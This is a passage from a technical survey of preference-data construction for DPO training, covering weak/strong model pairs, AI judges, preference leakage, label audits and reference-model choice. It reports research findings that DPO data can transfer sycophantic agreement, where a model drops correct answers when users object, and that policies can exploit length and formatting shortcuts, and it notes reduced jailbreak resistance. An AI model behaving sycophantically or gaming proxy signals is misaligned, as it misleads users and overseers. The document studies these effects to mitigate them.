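| Tülu 3 pool with judge | – | 84.2 | 80.4 | 63.0 |

Training on responses from the best pair of small models, both from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, worked as well as training on the Tülu 3 data, which came from a pool of models. This was true although GPT-4o rated the pair's chosen responses lower, at an average of 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44 for those in the Tülu 3 data.

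A "weak" model can still be much better than the student at some tasks. Qwen 2.5 3B is about as good as the student on average, but on MATH, a set of competition problems, it scores 63.1 and the student 31.2. The student's rise to 42.6 on MATH is therefore no evidence that it surpassed its teacher. The IFEval result is better evidence, because Qwen 2.5 3B scores only 64.0 there and the student went from 71.3 to 78.6. The GSM8K result for Qwen 2.5 1.5B is also better evidence, because that model solves 66.2 per cent of the problems itself but helped the student reach 79.8.

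Model size was a reasonable substitute for a judge. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5 per cent of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. The recipe also worked on a second student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the judged data made for that model.

### How large a gap, and how good a chosen response

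Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of the seven Qwen 2.5 sizes from 0.5B to 72B, to separate the effect of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses from the effect of the chosen response's quality. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale. The student's performance rose with the average score gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data followed the same trend.

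The quality of the chosen response mattered mainly when it was low. Pairs with chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a much weaker model than the student, gave smaller gains than the gap between the two responses predicted. Once the model writing the chosen responses was about as good as the student, using a better one added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the teacher was stronger than the student, and stronger teachers helped more. Even so, DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model gained more than SFT on responses from the 72B model. That comparison may be unfair to SFT, because the student had already been trained with SFT on data from strong sources.

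Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse than before training. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both responses fell during training, a case of likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most harm when both responses are much better than anything the student would write, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

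These results suggest filtering out pairs whose responses are about equally good, and keeping pairs with a mediocre chosen response unless it falls well below the student's level. However, the 0.55 threshold applies to the average gap across a whole dataset, not to individual pairs.

The model that writes the chosen responses can also be better overall but worse at a particular skill. Qwen 2.5 3B resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) less well than the 1.5B model, averaging 57.6 against 71.1. Training on responses from this pair lowered the student's resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the Tülu 3 data lowered it too, to 79.1, so the prompts the two datasets share probably account for much of the fall.

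### A proof for a simpler problem

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model is a direction θ in d-dimensional space, and it assigns a point x to class 1 if the dot product of θ and x is positive, and to the other class if it is negative. One direction, θ*, classifies every point correctly. Because the points are drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, a model's error rate is its angle from θ* divided by 180 degrees. A model with 80 per cent accuracy is therefore 36 degrees from θ*.

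Two teachers label every point. The better one has direction θ_c and its label is y_c, and the worse one has direction θ_r and its label is y_r. The student minimises

L = −(log p_θ(y_c | x) − log p_θ(y_r | x))

Where the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the point has no effect. Where they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's label. Averaged over all points, the update has the direction

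v = θ_c / ‖θ_c‖ − θ_r / ‖θ_r‖

The better teacher is closer to θ*, so v points partly towards θ* even if both teachers are poor. The rest of v consists of the teachers' errors. Let α_0, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with θ*. Training improves the student if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 · s

where s measures how far the errors in v line up with the student's own errors. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so s is close to zero and almost any gap between the teachers is enough. For a student with 80 per cent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 per cent, the left-hand side is 0.096. Geng and colleagues calculate that above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of such pairs of teachers improve the student.

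The guaranteed improvement can be very small, though. If all the errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, the student can reach at most 80.2 per cent. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up pointing in direction v, where its accuracy is 57 per cent, lower than either teacher's. The theorem therefore holds only for a limited length of training.

Some of the assumptions differ greatly from DPO. The classifier is linear, a perfect solution exists, and the loss has neither a reference model nor the weight that shrinks as a pair's margin grows. The most doubtful assumption is that the teachers' errors have nothing to do with the student's. Language models are trained on overlapping text, and two models from the same family share many tendencies. If the larger one also differs from the smaller in some consistent way unrelated to quality, that difference is part of v and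 the student learns it too.

### Olmo 3's preference data

The Allen Institute for AI applied the hypothesis at scale in its open model family, Olmo 3 (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The family includes a Think model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an Instruct model, which answers directly.

The Think model's developers had run out of useful examples for it to imitate, and further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made it worse. They kept Qwen3 32B for the chosen responses and used Qwen3 0.6B to write the rejected ones, for 200,000 prompts. After DPO, the 32B Think model's score rose from 66.2 to 70.7 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 75.8 to 81.9 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Its IFEval score fell from 83.9 to 80.6. This is a milder use of the idea than the small-model recipe, because Qwen3 32B was stronger than the student on both benchmarks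 that improved.

The Instruct model's dataset has about 260,000 pairs. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that 125,000 pairs come from the same two Qwen3 models, GPT-4.1 selected another 125,000 from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 are multi-turn conversations. The multi-turn pairs differ only in the last turn, so it is clear which turn the preference is about.

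For the judged half, the developers first took the pipeline from their earlier models and gave it a better judge and newer generators, but the results were no better and sometimes worse than with the old dataset. They think this was because nearly all the new generators were good, which left little contrast within a pair. They then made sure that weak models contributed to every set of responses, and used the worst response as the rejected one. *Olmo 3* describes these changes as critical, and reports that the judged and two-model pairs together worked better than the two-model pairs alone.

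In both kinds of pair, the chosen response tended to be longer, because judges tend to prefer long responses and larger models tend to write them. In the chat and multi-turn parts of the data, the developers therefore kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. They allowed larger differences in the other parts because extra length is useful for reasoning.

Most of the prompts came from the SFT dataset, with additions from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. To choose the mix, the developers started from 100,000 prompts sampled almost evenly across sources, then tested removing a subject or having one subject supply half of the data. The effects were hard to predict. For example, adding programming prompts lowered the programming scores. This may be because a prompt is useful only if the two responses to it differ in a way that teaches the skill. The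 developers then wrote nine candidate mixes by hand, and the best one did better than the almost even mix. More data did not always help, so they tuned the size of the dataset along with the learning rate.

With this dataset, the 7B Instruct model's MATH score rose from 65.1 after SFT to 79.6 after DPO, and its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 21.8 to 43.3 per cent. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 20.0 to 18.8.

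Geng and Lambert describe some problems that the benchmarks did not show. Development models identified themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. The final pipeline removes chosen responses that mention other developers' models but keeps rejected responses that do, on the theory that a mistake in a rejected response may provide useful contrast. Some models did better on tests for made-up facts but seemed to make up more in conversation, which Geng and Lambert attribute to length bias. Improving one stage at a time was also difficult. One SFT model scored lower than another but was far better after both had DPO training.

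### Testing a single pair of generators

A single pair of generators gives the policy an easy way to lower the loss without learning about quality. It can learn to recognise which model wrote a response. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put this in a formula. Let f be a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as bullet points, and let p_c and p_r be the shares of chosen and rejected responses that have it. Someone who sees only f can pick the chosen response with accuracy

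Acc_f = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If the larger model writes the chosen responses and uses bullet points in 80 per cent of them, while the smaller model writes the rejected responses and uses them in 30 per cent, bullet points alone predict which response was chosen with 75 per cent accuracy. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce this figure. With a varied pool of models, a model that often uses bullet points is sometimes on the chosen side and sometimes on the rejected side, so the differences can cancel. They will not cancel completely if better models use more bullet points in general.

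To test this, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a judged preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3, and had other models write new responses. They used five pairs of generators from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen. They trained for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs, using a form of the DPO loss that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. For a further dataset, they sorted nine generators into three tiers by benchmark score and labelled the response from the higher tier as chosen, without using a judge. The table gives the change in average score over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

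| Student | Judged pool | Single pair (mean of five) | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Single pairs did worse than the judged data on average, but not as consistently as Curci and colleagues conclude. For Mistral-7B, the Gemma 2 pair gained 0.80 points and one of the OLMo 2 pairs gained 0.53, so both did at least as well as the judged data.

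There is good evidence that the shortcuts exist. In the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs, the chosen response was longer in 81 to 87 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent in the judged data. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length bias, but formatting still distinguished chosen from rejected responses. On GSM8K problems, a simple classifier given only 11 formatting features, such as bold text or boxed answers, separated the two with an AUROC of 83 per cent for an OLMo 2 pair and 100 per cent for a second pair. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, so guessing gives 50 per cent.) During training, the implicit reward also ranked single-pair data correctly much more often than judged data, without a matching improvement on benchmarks.

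It is less clear that the shortcuts cause the poor scores. Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, which they considered impractical on such varied data. They tested the idea indirectly with the dataset with nine generators, which recovered between 16 and 39 per cent of the gap between single pairs and judged data for three students, and none of it for Mistral. Most of the judged data's advantage must therefore come from something else, such as the judge's choices or better responses. The gain for Qwen1.5-4B also depends entirely on IFEval, where its score rose by 9.1 points. Its average score on the other six benchmarks fell by 0.9 points.

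The study also conflicts with Geng and colleagues' results on closely related models. They found that data from a single pair of models matched the judged data for OLMo-2-7B-SFT. For OLMo2-1B-SFT, Curci and colleagues found an average change over four benchmarks of −0.14 points with single-pair data and +4.80 with judged data. The students differ in size, and Curci and colleagues did not try the pair that worked best for Geng and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B. In that pair, the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), so the student could not learn the preference simply by favouring longer responses. Tuning may also have contributed to the different results. Single-pair data often harmed the student at the highest learning rate, and Curci and colleagues extended their search to lower rates only after the first experiments.

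Together, the two studies support a narrower version of the hypothesis. The chosen responses don't have to be good, but being better than the rejected ones is not enough if the two also differ consistently in other ways. Mixing two-model pairs with judged pairs, as the Olmo 3 developers did, dilutes those other differences but does not remove them.

Blank and colleagues found a serious example in the Olmo 3 data. They measured sycophantic agreement using 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 11 different objections. This is the share of correct answers that a model changes to a wrong one when the user objects. The rate for the 7B Instruct model was 12 per cent after SFT and 32 per cent after DPO. Training on the two-model pairs alone gave 35 per cent, while training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses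 in the two-model pairs, has a rate 22.5 times that of Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. When they swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the student's rate fell to 0.6 per cent. Across 15 pairs of generators, the log ratio of the two generators' rates explained 76 per cent of the variation between students.

Reading the data would not have exposed the problem. Only 11 conversations in the dataset contain a user correcting a fact, and the assistant never wrongly gives in. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method flagged as the most likely causes did not reduce the effect. Blank and colleagues tested only students with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one form of sycophancy, so other traits may not transfer as readily. They recommend choosing two generators with similar rates of sycophancy, which a developer can check by giving both models the same questions and objections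 before generating any pairs.

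## Labelling the pairs: AI judges, reward models and people

A developer who takes every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model does not need a separate labelling step. When the responses come from a pool of models, the developer needs a way to decide which response is better. The developer can ask people, prompt a language model to act as judge, score the responses with a reward model or, for some tasks, run an automatic check such as a unit test.

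### One prompt and four responses

Suppose the prompt is "In no more than two sentences, explain why ice floats on water", and four models answer it:

- A explains in two sentences that water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid.
- B gives the same explanation with more detail, in six sentences.
- C says only that ice is lighter than water.
- D claims in two confident sentences that trapped air keeps ice afloat and that clear ice sinks.

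The AI judge receives the prompt, the responses and a rubric that defines each score from 1 to 5 for one aspect of quality. For instruction-following, a 5 might mean that the response meets every stated requirement. The judge scores four aspects in this way, and a program averages the scores.

| Response | Helpfulness | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
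| A | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.50 |

*Tulu 3* (2024) takes the response with the highest average as the chosen one and draws the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. Here A is the chosen response, and B, C and D are equally likely to be the rejected one. The policy learns to respect the limit if B is drawn, and learns some physics if D is drawn.

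The training pair then leaves out two of the responses and all 16 scores, so the DPO loss treats A's narrow win over B exactly like its wide win over D. Rejecting the worst response, as the Olmo 3 developers did, would always produce the pair A over D here. Four responses make six possible pairs, but using more of them may add little. When the Tülu 3 developers expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by using more pairs per prompt, average performance barely changed, though adding new prompts did help.

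An average can also hide a serious fault. If the judge overlooked the sentence limit and gave B a 5 for instruction-following, B would average 5.0 and become the chosen response. Training would then favour a response that breaks the instruction.

### From written principles to Tülu 3

AI feedback is older than DPO. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how to train a harmless but non-evasive assistant without human labels for harms. A language model compares two responses against a written principle and picks the one that fits better. These comparisons train a reward model for reinforcement learning. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Developers can change the objective by editing the principles, without collecting new human labels.

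In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) extended AI feedback to general assistant tasks. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 scored all 255,864 responses on the four aspects in the table above. It was given the four responses to a prompt together and had to give a reason for each score.

To test whether scoring aspects separately helps, Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averaged aspect scores and another on a single overall score, adding the same human-labelled data to both. The first predicted people's choices with 71.0 per cent accuracy across four datasets, and the second with 69.9 per cent. Most of the difference comes from one dataset, WebGPT. GPT-4 also saw the responses side by side when it scored the aspects, but one at a time when it gave the overall scores,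 and seeing them together may have helped as much as separating the aspects.

*Zephyr* (2023) used UltraFeedback for DPO, and its success helped to popularise both. In one published example of a side effect, the SFT model was asked to "roast" the user and made jokes about burnt chicken at a potluck. After DPO, the model instead offered constructive criticism of the user's creativity and communication skills, which was kinder but hardly what the user had asked for. A single example is weak evidence, although none of UltraFeedback's four aspects covers humour.

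Tülu 3 followed UltraFeedback's procedure but used newer models and far more prompts. The 70B model had its own dataset of 334,302 pairs. Training on the new data instead of UltraFeedback raised average scores by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 for the 70B model. Prompts the model had not seen during SFT worked slightly better than reused ones, and a mixture of the two worked best.

These datasets are now mainly of historical interest, although developers still reuse their prompts and procedures. Practice has changed. For example, in Olmo 3, from late 2025, an AI judge labelled only about half of the Instruct model's pairs.

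### People, reward models and automatic checks

AI labels cost much less than human labels. Scoring responses for Tülu 3 cost $10,000, or under 4 cents per prompt. If people earning $20 an hour did the same work and took five minutes to score the four responses to each prompt, it would cost about $450,000. Human-labelled datasets therefore tend to be smaller. HelpSteer2, a well-known example from 2024, has 10,681 prompts.

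AI labels often differ from people's. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, put human agreement with UltraFeedback's labels at 59 to 68 per cent. However, people disagreed with one another about as often in the DPO paper's summarisation test, so one person's label may be just as noisy. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that standard DPO assumes annotators share preferences, which can skew the model towards the majority view. Using an AI judge does not solve this, because it replaces many people's preferences with one model's.

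The Tülu 3 developers took prompts from the preference datasets HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and MultiPref, and used their own AI pipeline to generate and label new responses. Models trained on the new data did better than models trained on the original datasets. This result favours the pipeline as a whole but not necessarily its labels, because a fair comparison of labellers has to keep the responses the same.

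The developers compared five AI judges by training models on their labels for the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses. Models trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 57.3 over 12 benchmarks, and those trained on labels from Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, averaged 57.2. The weakest judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was 0.7 points behind GPT-4o. With differences this small, it is reasonable to choose between good judges on price and convenience, and the developers cite both as reasons for choosing GPT-4o.

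A reward model costs less to run than an AI judge because it returns one number per response and writes no explanation. The developer can score all the responses to a prompt and pair a high-scoring one with a low-scoring one. But a reward model is trained on earlier preference labels and can reproduce their errors. On the four human-labelled datasets, Cui and colleagues' best reward model ranked responses differently from people in 29 per cent of cases.

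Automatic checks can catch errors that an AI judge misses. For one part of the Tülu 3 data, the developers added constraints to prompts, such as a required format, and used the usual pipeline to make more than 66,000 pairs. A program then tested whether each chosen response met its constraints, and only about 26,000 did. The judge may still have ranked many of the other pairs correctly, since all four responses to a prompt could have failed, but the label "chosen" does not mean that a response did what the user asked.

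Adding the verified pairs raised the IFEval score by only 1 point and slightly lowered the average over all benchmarks. The final 8B mix used the unverified set. This fits the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that a flawed chosen response can still be useful if the rejected one is worse.

Developers can also construct pairs so that the label is known in advance. The Tülu 3 developers had GPT-4o rewrite a prompt to relax one of its constraints, so that a response to the new prompt would violate the original, and used that response as the rejected one. Nearly 20,000 such pairs improved IFEval scores significantly, with little reduction in the average score. Code-Preference-Pairs, a public dataset of about 55,000 programming examples, was made in a similar way, by inserting bugs into working code.

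Djuhera and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on the code pairs. Its score rose from 57.9 to 70.7 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, but fell from 55.0 to 45.1 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Reliable labels for one skill therefore do not prevent losses in others. The correct versions also have explanatory comments that the buggy versions lack, so the model may partly learn to write comments.

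### Length, position and style

AI judges' bias towards longer answers can move one model's AlpacaEval win rate by about 41 points. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval corrects only the benchmark score, after judging. For training data, developers can limit the difference in length within a pair, as the Olmo 3 developers did for chat. This reduces the advantage of longer answers but also removes pairs in which the longer answer really was better.

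A judge can also favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and keep only the pairs where the verdicts agree. This doubles the number of judge calls and discards close decisions. Shuffling the responses needs only one call per pair and is probably enough for most training data. If a judge picks the first response regardless of quality in 10 per cent of pairs, half of those picks will be wrong under random order, so 5 per cent of the labels will be wrong. The policy never sees the order, so it cannot learn to exploit this bias, whereas it can easily exploit a bias towards length by writing longer answers. But if one model's response always comes first, the same position bias favours that model's style throughout the dataset.

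Style is hard to separate from quality. Cui and colleagues included models of several sizes from the same family in their pool, so that similar writing would appear in both good and bad responses. This makes it harder for the policy to learn a family's style as a shortcut, but the judge may still prefer its own style.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives only thin evidence on self-preference. It compares AlpacaEval, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, with LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote. AlpacaEval ranked that version of GPT-4 one place higher than LMArena did, and it ranked three Vicuna models, which learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models, an average of 1.33 places higher. Four models are too few to estimate either effect, and the leaderboards differ in more than their judges.

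### When the judge is related to the training data

Most of Li and colleagues' study concerns preference leakage, in which a judge overrates a model because that model's training data came from the judge or a closely related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then used SFT to train a separate student on each set of answers. The students started from pretrained models to avoid traces of earlier instruction data. The three models that had written the answers then judged the students against one another on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

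Let W_ij be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. For two models i and j, the leakage score is

PLS = ½ [(W_ii − A_i) / A_i + (W_jj − A_j) / A_j], with A_i = (W_ii + W_ij) / 2 and A_j = (W_jj + W_ji) / 2

If each judge gives its own student 60 per cent and the other judge gives that student 40 per cent, each student averages 50 per cent and the score is 20 per cent. A score of zero means the judges show no net preference for their own students.

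With Mistral 7B students, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6 per cent, which would mean win rates of about 62 and 38 per cent if the students were evenly matched. The score was 16.4 per cent for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1 per cent for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with Qwen 2.5 14B students. The score depends on how far two judges' preferences differ, so a value near zero could also mean that both judges favour the same style.

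Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that supplied the training data, using the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison with Mistral 7B.

| Source of the training data | Training | Leakage score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the judge itself | SFT | 23.6 |
| Answers from a model trained on the judge's answers | SFT | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Answers from another model in the judge's series | SFT | 8.9 |
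| Answers from a different series by the same company | SFT | 2.8 |
| Preference labels from the judge | DPO | 5.2 |

The low DPO figure is encouraging, and Li and colleagues attribute it to pairwise training being less prone to memorisation. But it may also reflect a difference in training data, since the DPO students learned only from the judge's choices between two responses, while the SFT students copied the judge's own writing. The experiment did not test a dataset in which models from the judge's family also wrote many of the chosen responses, where leakage could be higher.

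The Tülu 3 comparison of labellers also suggests that training on a judge's labels alone gives a model little advantage when that judge scores it. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, but training on labels from a version of GPT-4 Turbo gave a win rate of 20.6 per cent, slightly below the 21.5 per cent with labels from Llama 3.1 405B.

Leakage seems to work partly through surface features. When a small model rewrote the students' responses to remove their style before judging, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, and removing the formatting reduced it to 9.8 per cent. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, but a simple trained classifier identified which of the three students had written a response with 82.4 per cent accuracy. Asking a judge whether it recognises a response is therefore a poor test for leakage.

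Li and colleagues also tested remedies on human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a student of GPT-4's family. Without any remedy, GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related student more often than it wrongly favoured the opponent, by 17.8 percentage points. This gap was 18.3 points after prompting the judge to avoid bias, 18.7 after paraphrasing the responses, 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning, and 7.3 after calibrating the scores on a held-out set. Paraphrasing did not help here, although rewriting had helped in the earlier experiment, so it is not a dependable fix.

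A simpler precaution is to evaluate the model with a judge from a different company than the model that labelled or wrote the training data. But developers rarely disclose all their training data, so two models from different companies may still be related. Leakage also grew with the related model's share of the data, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. It was weakest on mathematics questions, which have definite answers.

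### The 2025 audit of open datasets

Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels in five public datasets: the Tülu 3 preference data, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, Code-Preference-Pairs, and a mixture of 44,218 pairs compiled for ORPO, a DPO variant. They scored both responses in every pair with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. In four of the datasets, FsfairX scored the rejected response higher in 20 to 30 per cent of pairs. The code pairs had fewer such conflicts, probably because a bug is easier to identify than a slightly less helpful answer.

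A conflict does not prove that the label is wrong. Suppose the labels are correct with probability a, the reward model is correct with probability b, and their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If FsfairX judges 80 per cent of pairs correctly and agrees with the labels on 75 per cent, about 92 per cent of the labels are correct, assuming the two make errors independently. Only about a quarter of the pairs on which they disagree would be mislabelled. Dropping all of those pairs would raise the accuracy of the remaining labels from 92 to 98 per cent, but would mostly discard correctly labelled pairs. FsfairX was also trained on UltraFeedback, so it probably shares some of that dataset's errors, and the labels could be less accurate than this estimate.

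Dropping the conflicting pairs nevertheless improved the average score in all ten comparisons. The table shows averages over 14 benchmarks for two models already trained with SFT on the Tülu 3 data. Before DPO, they scored 50.1 and 56.6.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, all pairs | Llama 3.1 8B, filtered | Qwen 2.5 7B, all pairs | Qwen 2.5 7B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
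| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| ORPO mixture | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

The gains are modest, but they came with less training data. Keeping only the 40 per cent of pairs with the largest reward gaps worked less well. On HelpSteer3, a newer human-labelled dataset, it lowered the average by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen, while removing only the conflicting pairs raised the average by 0.7 for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the largest gaps also removes far more data, which may explain part of the loss.

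Djuhera and colleagues then built UltraMix, a set of 190,000 pairs, from the five datasets. They kept pairs with clear prompts, a label that matched the reward model's ranking and a fairly high score for the chosen response. They removed duplicates and added back examples of skills that the filters had made too rare. The Tülu 3 dataset supplied 81 per cent of the pairs in UltraMix, which is 30 per cent smaller. Across eight models, training on UltraMix gave average scores 1.1 to 2.5 points higher than training on the Tülu 3 data.

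Label filtering was needed for this result but was not enough on its own. Without it, the Llama model's average fell from 56.0 to 52.9. Label filtering alone gave an average of 51.7, below the 54.0 from the unfiltered Tülu 3 data. The mix of subjects therefore matters too.

The size of UltraMix's advantage is less certain. Djuhera and colleagues adjusted the mix after seeing weak results on some of the benchmarks they also used for the final comparison, which probably inflates its scores. They credit the last improvement, 0.7 points for Llama, to 3,000 added instruction-following examples. But judging from their breakdown by source, the number of UltraFeedback pairs also fell by almost 9,000 in that step, so the added examples may not account for the whole gain.

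## Choosing the reference model

DPO scores each response by how far its probability has moved from the reference model's, so the choice of reference affects the loss on every pair in the dataset. Most developers use a frozen copy of the SFT model. Researchers have also tried stronger models, a reference that is updated along with the policy during training, and a reference already trained with DPO.

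### Why the SFT model is the usual reference

In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the SFT model writes both responses in every pair, and training then starts from that model. A frozen copy of it is a good reference because it gives a reasonable probability to all the training responses, since the same model wrote them. Using this reference also keeps the policy close to a model that already writes coherent answers.

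Public datasets often contain responses from models other than the one being trained. When the SFT model that generated them was not available, as in the dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses and used it as the reference. This reduces the mismatch between the reference and the unknown model that generated the data.

The mismatch matters because DPO's implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability changes relative to the reference, however unlikely the response is. Suppose the reference model's own 200-token answers have log-probabilities of about −70, while a chosen response from another model has −300. If training raises the chosen response's log-probability to −280, the log-ratio is 20 and the implicit reward at β = 0.1 is 2, which is a large gain. But the response remains far less likely than anything the model would normally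 write, so the loss can fall without any improvement in the model's own answers.

Low probabilities are also easier to change. A language model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its probability by about 2.7 if it started at 0.001, but only by 1.07 if it started at 0.9. Small changes to the model can therefore produce large log-ratios on unlikely text.

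Fine-tuning on the chosen responses raises their probability and, as Hong and colleagues found, usually that of the rejected responses too. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) prepared Pythia models this way for dialogue and summarisation. But this step makes sense only if the chosen responses are worth imitating. Geng and colleagues found that SFT on chosen responses from a weak model made the student worse. With such data, it seems safer to keep the existing SFT model as the reference and accept some mismatch.

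### The reference as a weight on examples

Let Δ be a model's log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one. The weight in the DPO gradient is then

λ = σ(β(Δ_ref − Δ_θ))

where Δ_ref is the reference's gap and Δ_θ the policy's. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, describe the reference as a data weight adjuster for this reason. Take β = 0.1 and a policy that finds both responses equally likely, so that Δ_θ = 0. A reference gap of +10 gives a weight of σ(1), or 0.731, and a gap of −10 gives σ(−1), or 0.269. The pair whose label matches the reference's ranking has almost three times the influence of the other.

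If the reference model is a frozen copy of the SFT model, all preference pairs have equal weight at the first training step, and their weights diverge only as training proceeds. With a different reference model, the weights are unequal from the first step.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes HyPO to address the problem Yang and colleagues raised, that a pair's weight fades before the policy ranks the pair correctly. HyPO replaces a negative reference gap with zero. With β = 0.1, a reference gap (Δ_ref) of −10 and a policy gap of −2, this raises the weight from 0.31 to 0.55. Pairs with a positive reference gap keep the ordinary DPO loss.

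Negative gaps are common. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that two SFT models gave the chosen response the higher probability in only about 44 per cent of UltraFeedback's validation pairs. Length probably explains part of this, since judges tend to prefer longer responses, which have lower log-probabilities. Replacing such a gap with zero would then train the policy to make a long response more probable than a short one, which is much more than the label implies.

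### How tightly to hold the policy

Liu and colleagues used DPO to train two SFT models with 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, at several values of β. One was the SFT model from which Zephyr was trained, based on Mistral 7B, and the other was Tülu 2, based on Llama 2. The reference for each was a frozen copy of the same SFT model. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates and, for the Mistral model, the share of validation pairs in which the policy's own probability was higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one.

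| β | Mistral win rate | Mistral pairs ranked correctly | Tülu 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 7.57 | 43.5 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4 | degenerate |

The best values of β, 0.01 and 0.02, are well below the 0.1 originally used to train Zephyr and Tülu 2. But halving Tülu 2's best β took it below its SFT score, and halving it again made the model degenerate. So a reference model can look like a poor choice merely because β is too high or too low.

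The ranking column weakens the case for HyPO somewhat, because the Mistral policy ranked the most pairs correctly at β = 0.005 but produced better answers at 0.01. A policy can produce good answers without giving the chosen response more probability than the rejected one in every pair.

At low β, training drastically changed the probabilities of a few tokens. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, and outputs became longer. A fall of 10 in a token's log-probability makes it about 22,000 times less likely. The DPO loss sums over the whole response, so it does little to prevent such large changes to individual tokens.

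Liu and colleagues also tried removing only the reference from the loss. The Mistral model's best win rate was 12.84, and its answers were more than twice as long as with ordinary DPO. Another version kept a reference but did not give it the prompt, and scored 13.63. Even an imperfect reference might therefore be useful, although losses designed to work without one add other safeguards.

### Stronger models as references

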